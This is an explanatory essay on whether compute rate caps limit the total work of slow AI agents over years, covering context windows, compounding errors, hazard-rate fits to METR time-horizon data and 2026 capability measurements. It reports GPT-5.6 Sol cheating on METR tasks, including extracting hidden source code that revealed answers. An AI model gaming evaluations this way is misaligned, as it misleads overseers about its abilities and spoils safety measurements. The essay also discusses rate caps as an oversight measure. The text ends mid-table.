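# Long-horizon coherence and memory as a limit on the total work of slowed AI agents

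## What a rate cap limits and what an agent needs to work for years

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Some proposals for governing AI would limit how fast such programs run. A rate cap is a legal or hardware limit on how much computation an AI system may perform per second while running, and a slowed agent is one that works under such a cap. A rate cap limits what an agent gets done in a day. It is less clear that it limits what the agent gets done in ten years, because a slow agent that never stops can still do a lot of work. How much it does over that time depends on whether it can keep a long project coherent for years, which has more to do with memory, errors and goals than with speed.

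### Tokens, the loop and the context window

A language model takes in and produces text in units called tokens, each a short word or a piece of a longer one. It generates them one at a time, and each token requires a certain amount of arithmetic. Engineers measure this arithmetic in floating-point operations, or FLOP (one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication). They call running a finished model inference, to distinguish it from training. For a given model, a limit on FLOP per second is therefore also roughly a limit on tokens per second.

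A model on its own only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a harness, the software that runs the model in a loop, gives it tools and manages its memory. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the loop in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which takes a user's input and has the model generate either a tool call or a reply. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* gives the example of a request to fix a bug in a program's login code. The agent might look through the relevant files, run the existing tests to find what is broken, change the code and test it again, then fix a style error and run the tests a final time. The model does the reasoning at each step, while the harness executes the commands, collects their output and decides when the loop is done.

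The agent's history grows with every step, and the harness has to send it to the model again each time. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* defines the context window as the maximum number of tokens a model can use in one inference call, input and output together, and warns that an agent making hundreds of tool calls could use it all up. The agent then has to continue without some of its history. Long-running agents also work in separate sessions, each of which "begins with no memory of what came before", according to Anthropic engineers quoted in VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem*. Harnesses make up for this with compaction, which replaces a long history with a shorter summary, and with stored memory, meaning notes and files that outlast a session.

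An agent's limits depend on both its model and its harness, and developers can change either. *Scaling Managed Agents*, which describes Anthropic's own engineering work, says that a harness encodes assumptions about what the model cannot do, and that these assumptions become outdated as models improve.

### Aguirre's cap of 10^20 FLOP per second

The physicist Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, sets out a detailed proposal for a rate cap in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He argues that governments should stop companies from building autonomous, general AI that outperforms human experts, and that hard caps on computation can do much to achieve this. The chapter *How to not build AGI* proposes a limit of 10^20 FLOP per second on running a system, which could be adjusted later, and a separate cap on total computation.

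The main purpose of a rate cap is to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, in which AI systems improve themselves until they far outstrip people. Aguirre writes that the caps keep AI from being too powerful and from "operating too quickly". He also argues that people cannot stay meaningfully involved in supervising a system that runs dramatically faster than they do, and his later essay *Control Inversion* lists the gap in speed among the reasons human control of a superintelligence would fail. These reasons all concern pace, so a cap may let people keep up without limiting what a system gets done over decades.

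The *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human* define the rate as the computation that goes into producing the next output, divided by the time since the last one. The count includes every computation that could have changed the output, including the work of other AI systems, and stops only where a human has significantly changed the input. Ten agents would therefore count together if they pass work to one another, but separately if they work on unrelated jobs.

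Rate caps differ from the "pacing" that over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies have called for in an open letter. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests, for example, that companies spend at least 70% of their computing power serving outside customers, or use only models at least nine months old for AI research. Such rules delay more capable models but let a finished model run as fast as its hardware allows.

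### From FLOP to tokens

By a common rule of thumb, a model uses about two FLOP per token for each active parameter, meaning each adjustable number it uses to produce that token. A model with a trillion active parameters therefore needs about 2×10^12 FLOP per token, so Aguirre's cap of 10^20 FLOP per second allows it about 50 million tokens per second. No single stream of text runs nearly that fast, so a system would use the allowance to run a large number of copies in parallel.

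Aguirre uses a much higher figure, 560 trillion FLOP per token for the original GPT-4, and estimates that about 7 tokens per second matches the speed of human thought. Even with that figure, the cap allows roughly 180,000 tokens per second, or 25,000 times human pace. Systems that produce huge amounts of reasoning for each answer come much closer to the limit. Aguirre estimates that OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, used so much computation on the puzzles of the ARC-AGI test that matching a competent human's speed would have taken around 10^20 FLOP per second. His cap therefore holds such a system close to human pace, but leaves an ordinary agent free to run far faster.

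A cap that slowed an ordinary agent to human pace would have to be far lower than Aguirre's. The running example here is an agent with a trillion active parameters that produces 10 tokens per second, a little above his figure for human thought. It needs 2×10^13 FLOP per second, one five-millionth of what his cap allows. The table compares this with two other levels he mentions: 10^18 FLOP per second, the cluster size at which his scheme would require a remote regulator's permission, and 10^16, the limit in another of his worked examples.

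| Limit (FLOP per second) | Tokens per second, trillion-parameter model | Time to produce 316 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 50 million | 6 seconds |
| 10^18 | 500,000 | 11 minutes |
| 10^16 | 5,000 | 18 hours |
| 2×10^13 | 10 | 1 year |

The cap in the bottom row would be hard to enforce. Aguirre puts a top-end consumer graphics card, the RTX 4090, at 330 trillion FLOP per second, about 16 times what the slowed agent uses. One such card could not hold a trillion-parameter model in its memory, but a handful of machines could, and a regulator would have to find them. The cap he proposes affects only very large clusters of specialised chips.

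The running example counts only the tokens that the agent produces, but processing input text also takes computation. At 2×10^13 FLOP per second, a model would need almost three hours to process a history of 100,000 tokens from scratch. Harnesses avoid most of this by caching earlier results, and InfoQ lists avoiding cache misses among the functions of the Codex loop. The example assumes that the cache works well.

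### Rate times time

A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so an agent running at 10 tokens per second produces about 316 million tokens a year. A person thinking at Aguirre's figure of 7 tokens per second for 2,000 working hours produces about 50 million. The slowed agent produces about six times as much, mostly because it runs day and night all year.

An agent may also get more out of each token. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents are typically several times faster than human experts on the tasks they complete. METR attributes this largely to agents taking fewer actions, since they often write code in one go where a person would try things out, and they have less to look up. A rate cap removes the advantage of typing fast but not the advantage of needing fewer steps.

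Write r for the rate in tokens per second, t for the running time in seconds and u for the useful work in an average token. The total work W, everything the agent usefully completes over its whole run, is then

W = r × t × u

A rate cap limits r but not t, so it does not by itself limit total work. As long as u stays the same, W grows for as long as the agent runs, and an agent running at half the rate for twice as long does the same total work.

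That describes the formula, but in practice time is limited. To match what a system at Aguirre's cap could produce in one day, the slowed agent would need five million days, or nearly 14,000 years. A cap at human pace therefore puts some totals out of reach over any period that people plan for. But a single agent could still produce over 3 billion tokens in a decade.

### The argument from lost coherence

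Everything above assumes that u stays constant. If an agent gradually loses track of what it is doing, its later tokens are worth less than its earlier ones. Eventually they are worth nothing, or less than nothing if they spoil sound work. Total work then levels off however long the agent runs. If it levels off before the slowed agent has done much, the rate cap would also limit total work, even though it directly limits only the rate.

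This argument holds only if agents lose coherence over long runs and a slow pace leaves them with less done by the time they lose it. If an agent breaks down after 100 million tokens, a slowed agent gets there in about four months and a fast one in moments, but both have produced the same number of tokens. The slow pace has only delayed the work, unless someone wants to start over. If the agent instead breaks down after a certain number of months, say because its notes are out of date, the slowed agent has done less.

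*On Economics of A(S)I Agents* (Stakenborg, 2026) makes a related economic argument that weak coherence makes long autonomous work uneconomic, because the number of attempts per success climbs steeply with the length of the task. In Stakenborg's base case, an agent that completes five-hour tasks half the time needs about 20 attempts on average to finish one 40-hour task under the milder of the two failure models she compares, and 256 under the harsher one. She concludes that this gives safety work more time, but that the extra time disappears if agents learn to stay coherent over long tasks as people do. Her five-hour starting point will date quickly, but the reasoning also applies to slowed agents, except that their failed attempts would use up months as well as money.

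In *Slowed ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Lester Leong treats total intelligence as quality times speed times the number of agents, and proposes lowering the speed so that people can judge the output at their own pace. He asks the reader to imagine a plant that produces a theory on a par with Einstein's relativity over 30 or 40 years. The example works only if the plant stays coherent for all that time. Leong takes this for granted, but the argument from lost coherence denies it.

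A commenter on Leong's follow-up post, *AI alignment via slow substrates*, objected that a slow player of a strategy game would rely on automated defences and long-range planning, where a fast one would micromanage. Tests that simply slow down an agent built for full speed will therefore make slowed agents look less capable, and so safer, than they are. Similarly, an agent that loses coherence in a long run today may do so partly because nobody built it for long runs.

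### Goal, state and plan

"Coherence" covers three things that can fail separately. Suppose a slowed agent has three years to rewrite an insurer's old claims software in a modern programming language without changing what it does.

The agent has to keep the same goal. In the third year it should still be trying to reproduce the old behaviour, not just to get the tests to pass. It also needs an accurate record of which parts are finished, which only look finished, what it has already tried and why that failed. And it needs a workable plan, with ordered steps from the present state to the goal, that it revises when the facts change.

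An agent with the right goal and perfect notes can still plan badly, for example by spending six months polishing easy modules while the hard one waits. Anthropic's engineers found something like a planning failure in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, which would wrap up tasks too early as it approached the limit of its context window. They responded by adding context resets to the harness, which may well fix that problem. But a reset doesn't correct bad notes. If the notes list a broken module as finished, an agent that starts afresh from them will build on it. An agent with accurate notes can also know exactly how the work stands and still start working towards a different goal.

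### Projects and independent tasks

How much coherence an agent needs depends on the work. METR considers solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems in a row to be a one-hour task done 1,000 times, rather than a 1,000-hour task. Searching a 10-million-word text for a few buried facts is similar, because many people or many AI calls could divide the text among themselves. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Here, a project means one body of work whose parts depend on one another.

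The argument from lost coherence does not apply to independent tasks. If each task takes 100,000 tokens, the slowed agent finishes one in just under three hours and about 3,000 in a year. It can forget each task once it is done, so it needs to stay coherent for only three hours at a time, and its total work is still its rate multiplied by its running time. The cap also does little to slow such work overall, because under Aguirre's way of counting, 1,000 slowed agents on unrelated problems are 1,000 separate systems, each with its own full allowance.

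A project can't use either of these escapes. Agents working on the same project have to read each other's results, so the cap applies to their combined computation. The work also outgrows any one context window. If a window holds a million tokens, the slowed agent fills it with its own output in 28 hours, or sooner if files and test results take up part of the space. A year's output would fill it 316 times. The agent in the insurance example would have to carry its goal, record and plan from one window to the next more than 900 times in three years.

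## How errors compound over a long task

The agent that rewrites the insurer's software takes hundreds of thousands of steps, and a mistake in any of them could spoil the later ones. The simplest estimate of its chance of finishing assumes that each step succeeds independently and with the same probability. This estimate is too crude to trust, but better ones start from it.

### Independent steps

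Suppose a task has n steps and an agent gets each one right with probability p. If errors are independent and any one of them ruins the task, the chance of success is p^n. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 90% chance of completing a 10-step task, a 37% chance of completing a 100-step task and a less than 1% chance of completing a 500-step task.

People often cite this formula as bad news for agents. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that it also works the other way. The number of steps H that an agent completes with probability s is

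H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task without an error. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of finishing a 693-step task. The two agents would score almost the same on a test of single steps, even though one can do tasks ten times as long.

The slowed agent produces 316 million tokens a year, or 316,000 steps if each step takes 1,000 tokens. To have even odds of completing a year without an error, it could average no more than one error in about 456,000 steps. That limit would apply only if every error were fatal. Agents, like programmers, fix most of their mistakes, so the relevant rate is that of errors they never correct.

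### Ord's half-life

METR's data allow a rough estimate of that rate. METR ran agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and recorded how long people needed for the same tasks. It used these results to calculate each agent's task horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation for how success falls as tasks get longer. He assumed a constant hazard rate, meaning that the chance of a fatal error in the next minute of work, given none so far, is the same throughout the task. If t is the time a human needs for the task and T is the agent's 50% horizon, the chance of success is

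S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, and T is the agent's half-life. An agent with a half-life of one working day has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work and a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. If it gets through Monday, its odds for Tuesday are still 50%, because under this model past success doesn't affect the chance of future success. The risk also doesn't depend on how the task is divided, so an hour of work carries the same risk whether it is counted as one block or as sixty minutes.

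The model also predicts how much shorter a task has to be for an agent to do it more reliably. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon a seventh and the 99% horizon a seventieth. METR had estimated horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model in its data at the time. That ratio is about a quarter instead of a third, a difference Ord attributed to noise.

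A constant hazard fit people less well than it fit agents. People completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so with a constant hazard they would have completed about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier failures, and he took the agents' close fit to a constant hazard as a sign that they were not very good at this.

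### A hazard that falls

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool in the study of survival times. It adds one number, the shape k:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

When k = 1, this is Ord's model. The hazard rises over time if k is above 1, as it does for a machine that wears out, and falls if k is below 1. Every AI model had a k below 1. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives Hamilton's results as 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. On this reading, an agent that has worked on a task for a few hours without failing is less likely to fail in the next hour than it was in the first, and the effect is stronger for people.

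In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord changed his mind and concluded that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate / half-life". A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well, but that parameter, the shape, was significantly below 1 for every model. He noted that progress over the years had lowered the hazard throughout the task but had hardly changed the shape. He had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a more human shape, because its 50% horizon was long and its 80% horizon was only average, but it did not, and he could not explain why.

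The shape matters a lot on long tasks. For example, an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours might be given a task that would take a person 160 hours, or about a month of full-time work.

| Shape of the hazard | Success on the 160-hour task | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant (k = 1) | 0.1% | 14 minutes |
| k = 0.9 | 0.4% | 9 minutes |
| k = 0.6 | 6% | 50 seconds |
| k = 0.37 | 20% | under 1 second |

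Every row has the same 50% horizon, so a lower shape parameter raises the success rate on tasks longer than that horizon and lowers it on shorter ones. The bottom right entry is hard to take literally, which suggests that the Weibull curve is unreliable this far from the middle of the data, where most of the evidence lies.

METR uses a log-logistic curve, S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^β), where β sets how steeply success falls. It fits slightly better than the Weibull, but the data don't settle which is right because the two curves are very close in the middle and differ mainly at the ends. Ord puts the Weibull's 99% horizon at a twentieth of the log-logistic one. The ratio depends on the fitted slopes, and it is closer to a fifth for a Weibull shape of 0.6 and a log-logistic curve that is equally steep at the halfway point. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he found it more plausible before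 seeing the data, but he regards 99% horizons as deeply uncertain.

If an agent needs as many tokens for a task as a person thinks while doing it (7 per second, on Aguirre's estimate), the slowed agent's output for a year corresponds to about 12,500 hours of human work. For an agent with a 16-hour horizon, the Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6 gives a practically zero chance of completing a project of that size, and the matching log-logistic curve gives 0.4%. Neither figure deserves much weight, because nobody has data on projects close to that size. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, lists as an open problem whether any general theory can predict reliability over long tasks. Still, on all of these curves, an agent with a 16-hour horizon is very unlikely to complete a year-long project unless something catches its errors and lets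 it resume from sound work.

### Hazard per unit of work

In all these formulas, t is the time a human would need for the task. It measures the amount of work, not how fast the agent does it, so a rate cap does not change t.

At 7 tokens per second, 160 hours of a person's work comes to about 4 million tokens. An agent that needs the same number would take 11 hours at 100 tokens per second, while the slowed agent would take nearly five days. Slowing the agent does not make it less reliable. With a shape parameter of 0.6, both agents have a 6% chance of success because they go through the same steps with the same chances to go wrong.

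The slowed agent does lose more time to each failure. At a 6% success rate, an agent needs about 16 attempts on average. If every attempt runs to the end, that takes the faster agent about a week and the slowed agent ten or eleven weeks. As long as errors depend on the amount of work done, the cap only delays the project. Some hazards depend on elapsed time instead, such as a password that expires, but METR's curves don't cover them.

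### Long tasks are also harder tasks

METR's long tasks differ from its short ones in more than length, which is a more basic problem with the curves. A task that takes an expert eight hours probably also contains something harder than anything in a ten-minute task.

Jacob Hilton's *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* shows that difficulty alone can produce METR's curve. Hilton supposes that an agent fails a task if the hardest part is beyond it. In his toy version, the task gets a number of random draws proportional to its length, and the model gets a number proportional to its ability. The model succeeds if its highest draw beats the task's highest. Each draw is equally likely to be the highest overall, so the model's chance of success is its share of the draws. This gives exactly the log-logistic curve, with a slope β of 1. The fitted slopes for models from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet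 were fairly close to that, ranging from 0.71 to 1.13, while the slope for humans was 0.56.

Hilton's agent would complete 9% of tasks at ten times its horizon, but errors do not accumulate in his model, so the agent could reliably finish a project made up of easy parts, however long it was. He grants that agents also fail at easier subtasks, which his model leaves out, just as Ord's leaves out recovery from small errors. Ord replied that he saw the constant hazard rate as a first approximation and expected another model to improve on it.

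Differences in difficulty between tasks can also make a constant hazard look like a falling one. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of 10 hours, and half are easy, with a half-life of 100 hours. An agent then completes 25% of 100-hour tasks and 12.5% of 200-hour tasks, though a single constant hazard would predict about 6% for the 200-hour tasks. The hazard seems to have dropped, even though it is constant in every task, because almost every hard task has failed by 100 hours. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

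Zhao shows that a log-logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less can come from tasks with constant hazards, and also from tasks in which the hazard rises. Even a perfectly precise measurement of such a curve therefore cannot show that the hazard falls within a task. This undercuts the conclusion that Hamilton and Ord drew, but the curves still describe how success varies from one task to another.

Running the same task several times helps to separate the two. If tasks differ a lot in difficulty, repeated runs of a task will mostly have the same result, because the agent either can do it or can't. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were unanimous, where independence would predict about 60%. With a constant hazard, succeeding at a task four times in a row is as hard as succeeding once at a task four times as long, so the horizon for four successes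 should be four times shorter than the ordinary one. Merlet Echavarría also analyzed METR's runs and found it only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. In Zhao's model this corresponds to a shape of about 1.6, so the hazard would rise as a task goes on.

That result also assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this in four preregistered experiments with two open reasoning models, on an artificial task where every step can be checked. Asking for twice as many steps lowered the models' average accuracy on the same first steps every time. Much of the effect came from the longer lists the models had to read.

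A separate experiment also fits badly with a falling hazard, under which the steepest losses come early. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks in stages by adding subtasks, and collected over 3,100 runs by GPT-5 variants and Claude 4 models. Success held steady or fell slightly at first, then dropped sharply. In web and robot tasks, the drop came after very few extensions. However, the stages were not equal amounts of work, so the results do not translate directly into a hazard curve.

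It is therefore unclear whether an agent's hazard rises or falls during a project. The 6% in the table is a reasonable guess at how often an agent with a 16-hour horizon would complete 160-hour tasks of the kind METR uses, but not a forecast of how the agent will be doing in the third year of the insurance project.

### Errors that lead to more errors

The formula p^n also assumes that one error does not make the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a simple task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

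Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But even the best in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting all of the first 15 turns right, and accuracy on individual turns fell over the run. To find out why, the researchers changed the history that the models saw. With an error-free history, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were still almost perfect at turn 100. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the history, accuracy at turn 100 dropped, and more errors made it drop further. They call this effect self-conditioning. Language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, so mistakes in the history make further mistakes more likely.

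Making models larger did not fix this. Thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning showed that they didn't look back at those answers. Ignoring earlier answers works for a running total if each turn supplies what the model needs, but it helps less in a project. The agent in the insurance example has to read the code it wrote last month, and it can't ignore that code if it is wrong.

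Later results suggest that the problem persists. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that GPT 4.1, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did 38% worse in mathematics and 40% worse in coding when their context contained mistakes. Seeing an error message can even hurt agents built on small models. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), such agents repeated a failed command word for word on 19% of items after seeing it fail, although it had not been their first choice on any of these items before. Replacing the failed command with a description of what went wrong removed most of the effect.

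In real runs, errors cluster. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs by Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models in software engineering, computer use and science. In software engineering, the models got 3.0% of steps wrong after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

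Task difficulty probably explains some of this gap too, since hard tasks produce more errors of every kind and these figures pool all tasks. The planted errors in Sinha and colleagues' experiment are better evidence that one error causes another. Clustering also lets agents go longer without an error than p^n predicts, though more errors tend to follow once one occurs. At the software engineering rates, about 5% of all steps are wrong. If those errors were spread evenly, an agent would have a 23% chance of completing 30 steps without one. Because they cluster, the chance is about 40%.

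### Where failed runs go wrong

The mistake that decides a failed run often comes early. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, had two people check each of 1,184 failed runs by seven models, mostly from 2025, on tasks in a command-line terminal. The median failed run had 27 steps. The decisive error typically came at step 7, the run could no longer be saved by about step 12, and the first sign of trouble was visible around step 16. In one run, an agent tried to move into a project's folder, the command failed without a message, and the agent built an entire website in the wrong place. It got its first error message at step 23.

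In 58% of failed runs, the agent already had the information it needed and ignored, forgot or misread it, or acted before checking, so most of these decisive errors did not come from a lack of skill. The most common single cause, at 31%, was an unverified assumption about the task or its surroundings.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found a similar pattern in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original error came, at the median, 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. An AI model annotated the runs and nobody checked how far human annotators would agree, so these percentages are rougher than those for the terminal runs.

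These early errors are weak evidence for a falling hazard. Both studies timed the decisive or original error only in failed runs, which can continue long after they can no longer succeed. In the terminal study, 82% of agents kept going, often repairing the wrong thing, and every wasted step makes the decisive error look earlier relative to the length of the run. Rahman and colleagues also found that about 43% of failed runs went wrong gradually, with no single turning point. A run of 27 steps is also very short compared with a project of 316,000 steps a year, in which every new module can introduce a false assumption.

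Agents do fix many errors. In 71% of the successful runs in the terminal study, the agent had recovered from at least one error. Agents may also get better at this within a run. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had already recovered from one error recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but from only 47.5% of those of a different type. This is one way the hazard could really fall during a project, at least while the agent remembers what it learned.

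Whether an agent recovers from a mistake depends heavily on the feedback it gets from its environment. Across all the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, agents still solved the task 30.5% of the time after a first mistake. In software engineering they overlooked their mistakes 76% of the time but still solved the task in 72% of cases, because failing tests and error messages showed them what was wrong. In computer use they usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19% of tasks, because they had no comparable way to confirm a fix. The insurance project is a favourable case because the agent can run the old and new software on the same claims and compare the results. In open-ended research there is often nothing to compare against, and a wrong result can go undetected for months.

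## How long a task agents can finish, and how fast that is growing

The 50% horizon sets the scale for all the curves that describe compounding errors. An agent with a 16-hour horizon is very unlikely to finish a project that takes a person a working year in one attempt, while an agent with a 2,000-hour horizon would finish about half of such projects. METR's estimate for the best public model rose from 59 minutes in early 2025 to about 12 hours in February 2026. If that growth continues and carries over to real projects, lost coherence may not limit slowed agents for long.

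### How METR measures a horizon

METR sets the scale by paying skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks. They have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. For tasks without reliable human times, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

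An agent attempts each task six times. Each run can take many steps, within a limit on tokens and time. METR checks the runs for cheating, scores them and fits its log-logistic curve to the results.

The resulting 50% horizon averages over tasks with very different success rates. GPT-5, a 2025 model, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An agent that fails a task therefore can't count on succeeding by trying again, and on a large project each new attempt takes a slowed agent weeks or months.

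The people METR hires have no background in the task. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the project would need less time. The tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and software can score the results. Agents did worse on METR's messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

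### Horizon and running time

A horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can finish, not how long the agent can run, so slowing an agent down does not shorten its horizon. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes an optional, higher-priced mode in which the same model generates tokens up to 2.5 times faster. There is no reason to expect the model to finish longer tasks in that mode.

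Agents can also run for much longer than their horizon. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the average OpenAI researcher used 5.7 eight-hour workdays of agent time per day, often with at least four agents running at once. That month, the agents finished fewer than half of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

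METR's runs have a time limit as well as a token limit, so an agent slowed to 10 tokens per second might run out of time on tasks that it could otherwise finish. Its measured horizon would then be shorter even though its coherence had not changed, so a fair test would limit only tokens.

### Measurements near the top of the range

METR's trend has sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), a LessWrong post, puts the doubling time at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Forecasters then underestimated progress in 2026. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than 15 hours. The longest measured at the time was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6, released two and a half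 months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) thought her forecast was much too conservative.

She did not take the 12 hours literally, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of them it had only guessed how long a person would need. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the tasks behind METR's original estimates had mostly taken people eight hours or less. By February, the best models could do nearly everything in the expanded set as well. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

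OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how unreliable time-horizon estimates can be. METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model on the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
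|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | outside the reliable range |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. The highest is 24 times the lowest, a gap of more than a year of progress at any doubling time METR has reported. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating does not solve the problem, because it removes all the data for several of the longest tasks. For estimating total work, it makes the most sense to count cheating as failure, because an agent that steals the answer has not done the work. But the resulting estimate of 11.3 hours may understate what Sol could do if it tried to do the tasks without cheating. METR relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals.

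In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved before. But it sometimes misread nuanced instructions, and in an open-ended research task it focused on poorly chosen measures of success. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

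In its November summary on the successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) called the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be verified. METR based that judgment mainly on one test, a budget version of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and on information from Anthropic, which could also review and edit the summary. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

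METR's update of November 20, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Progress on tasks that software can check is still exponential. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, gives the doubling time as four months. Measurements since 2024 point to about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase every year.

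Models did less well where success depends on judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. They are improving on judgment tasks too. On the design task, Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Newsroom America attributes the weaker performance on judgment tasks to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Developers can do this easily in mathematics and coding, but much less easily when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as when choosing a research direction. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

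### Objections to the statistics

METR's analysis treats the human time for each task as exactly known, even when it comes from a few attempts or a guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with that uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. If the human times are all wrong in the same direction by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon shifts by a factor of 2.3. An estimated horizon of 16 hours could then really be 7 hours or 37. At the present pace, horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in about four months.

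METR also averages only the successful human attempts. People who would have needed the longest are more likely to give up, so the average is too short. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. METR suspects an error in the opposite direction, because its testers lack context and so probably take longer than an expert who does such work every day. Both errors can be present, because they concern different people. No one has tested whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and the real growth is faster than the chart shows.

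Other critics doubt that an exponential is the right curve. METR replies that an exponential fit its original data, for models from 2019 to March 2025, much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a fixed date. It also considered a curve that levels off but saw no sign of a slowdown in the data, and without one, tiny differences in the measurements lead to very different predictions of where the curve would flatten. That is a fair reason not to fit such a curve, but it does not show that growth will continue.

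The 99% horizon would also be useful to people who care about long projects. METR does not publish one because measuring it would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

### Evidence from real work

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A November follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), examined where agents still perform unevenly and estimated how often they finished the tasks researchers gave them without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI reports the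 estimates as follows.

| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
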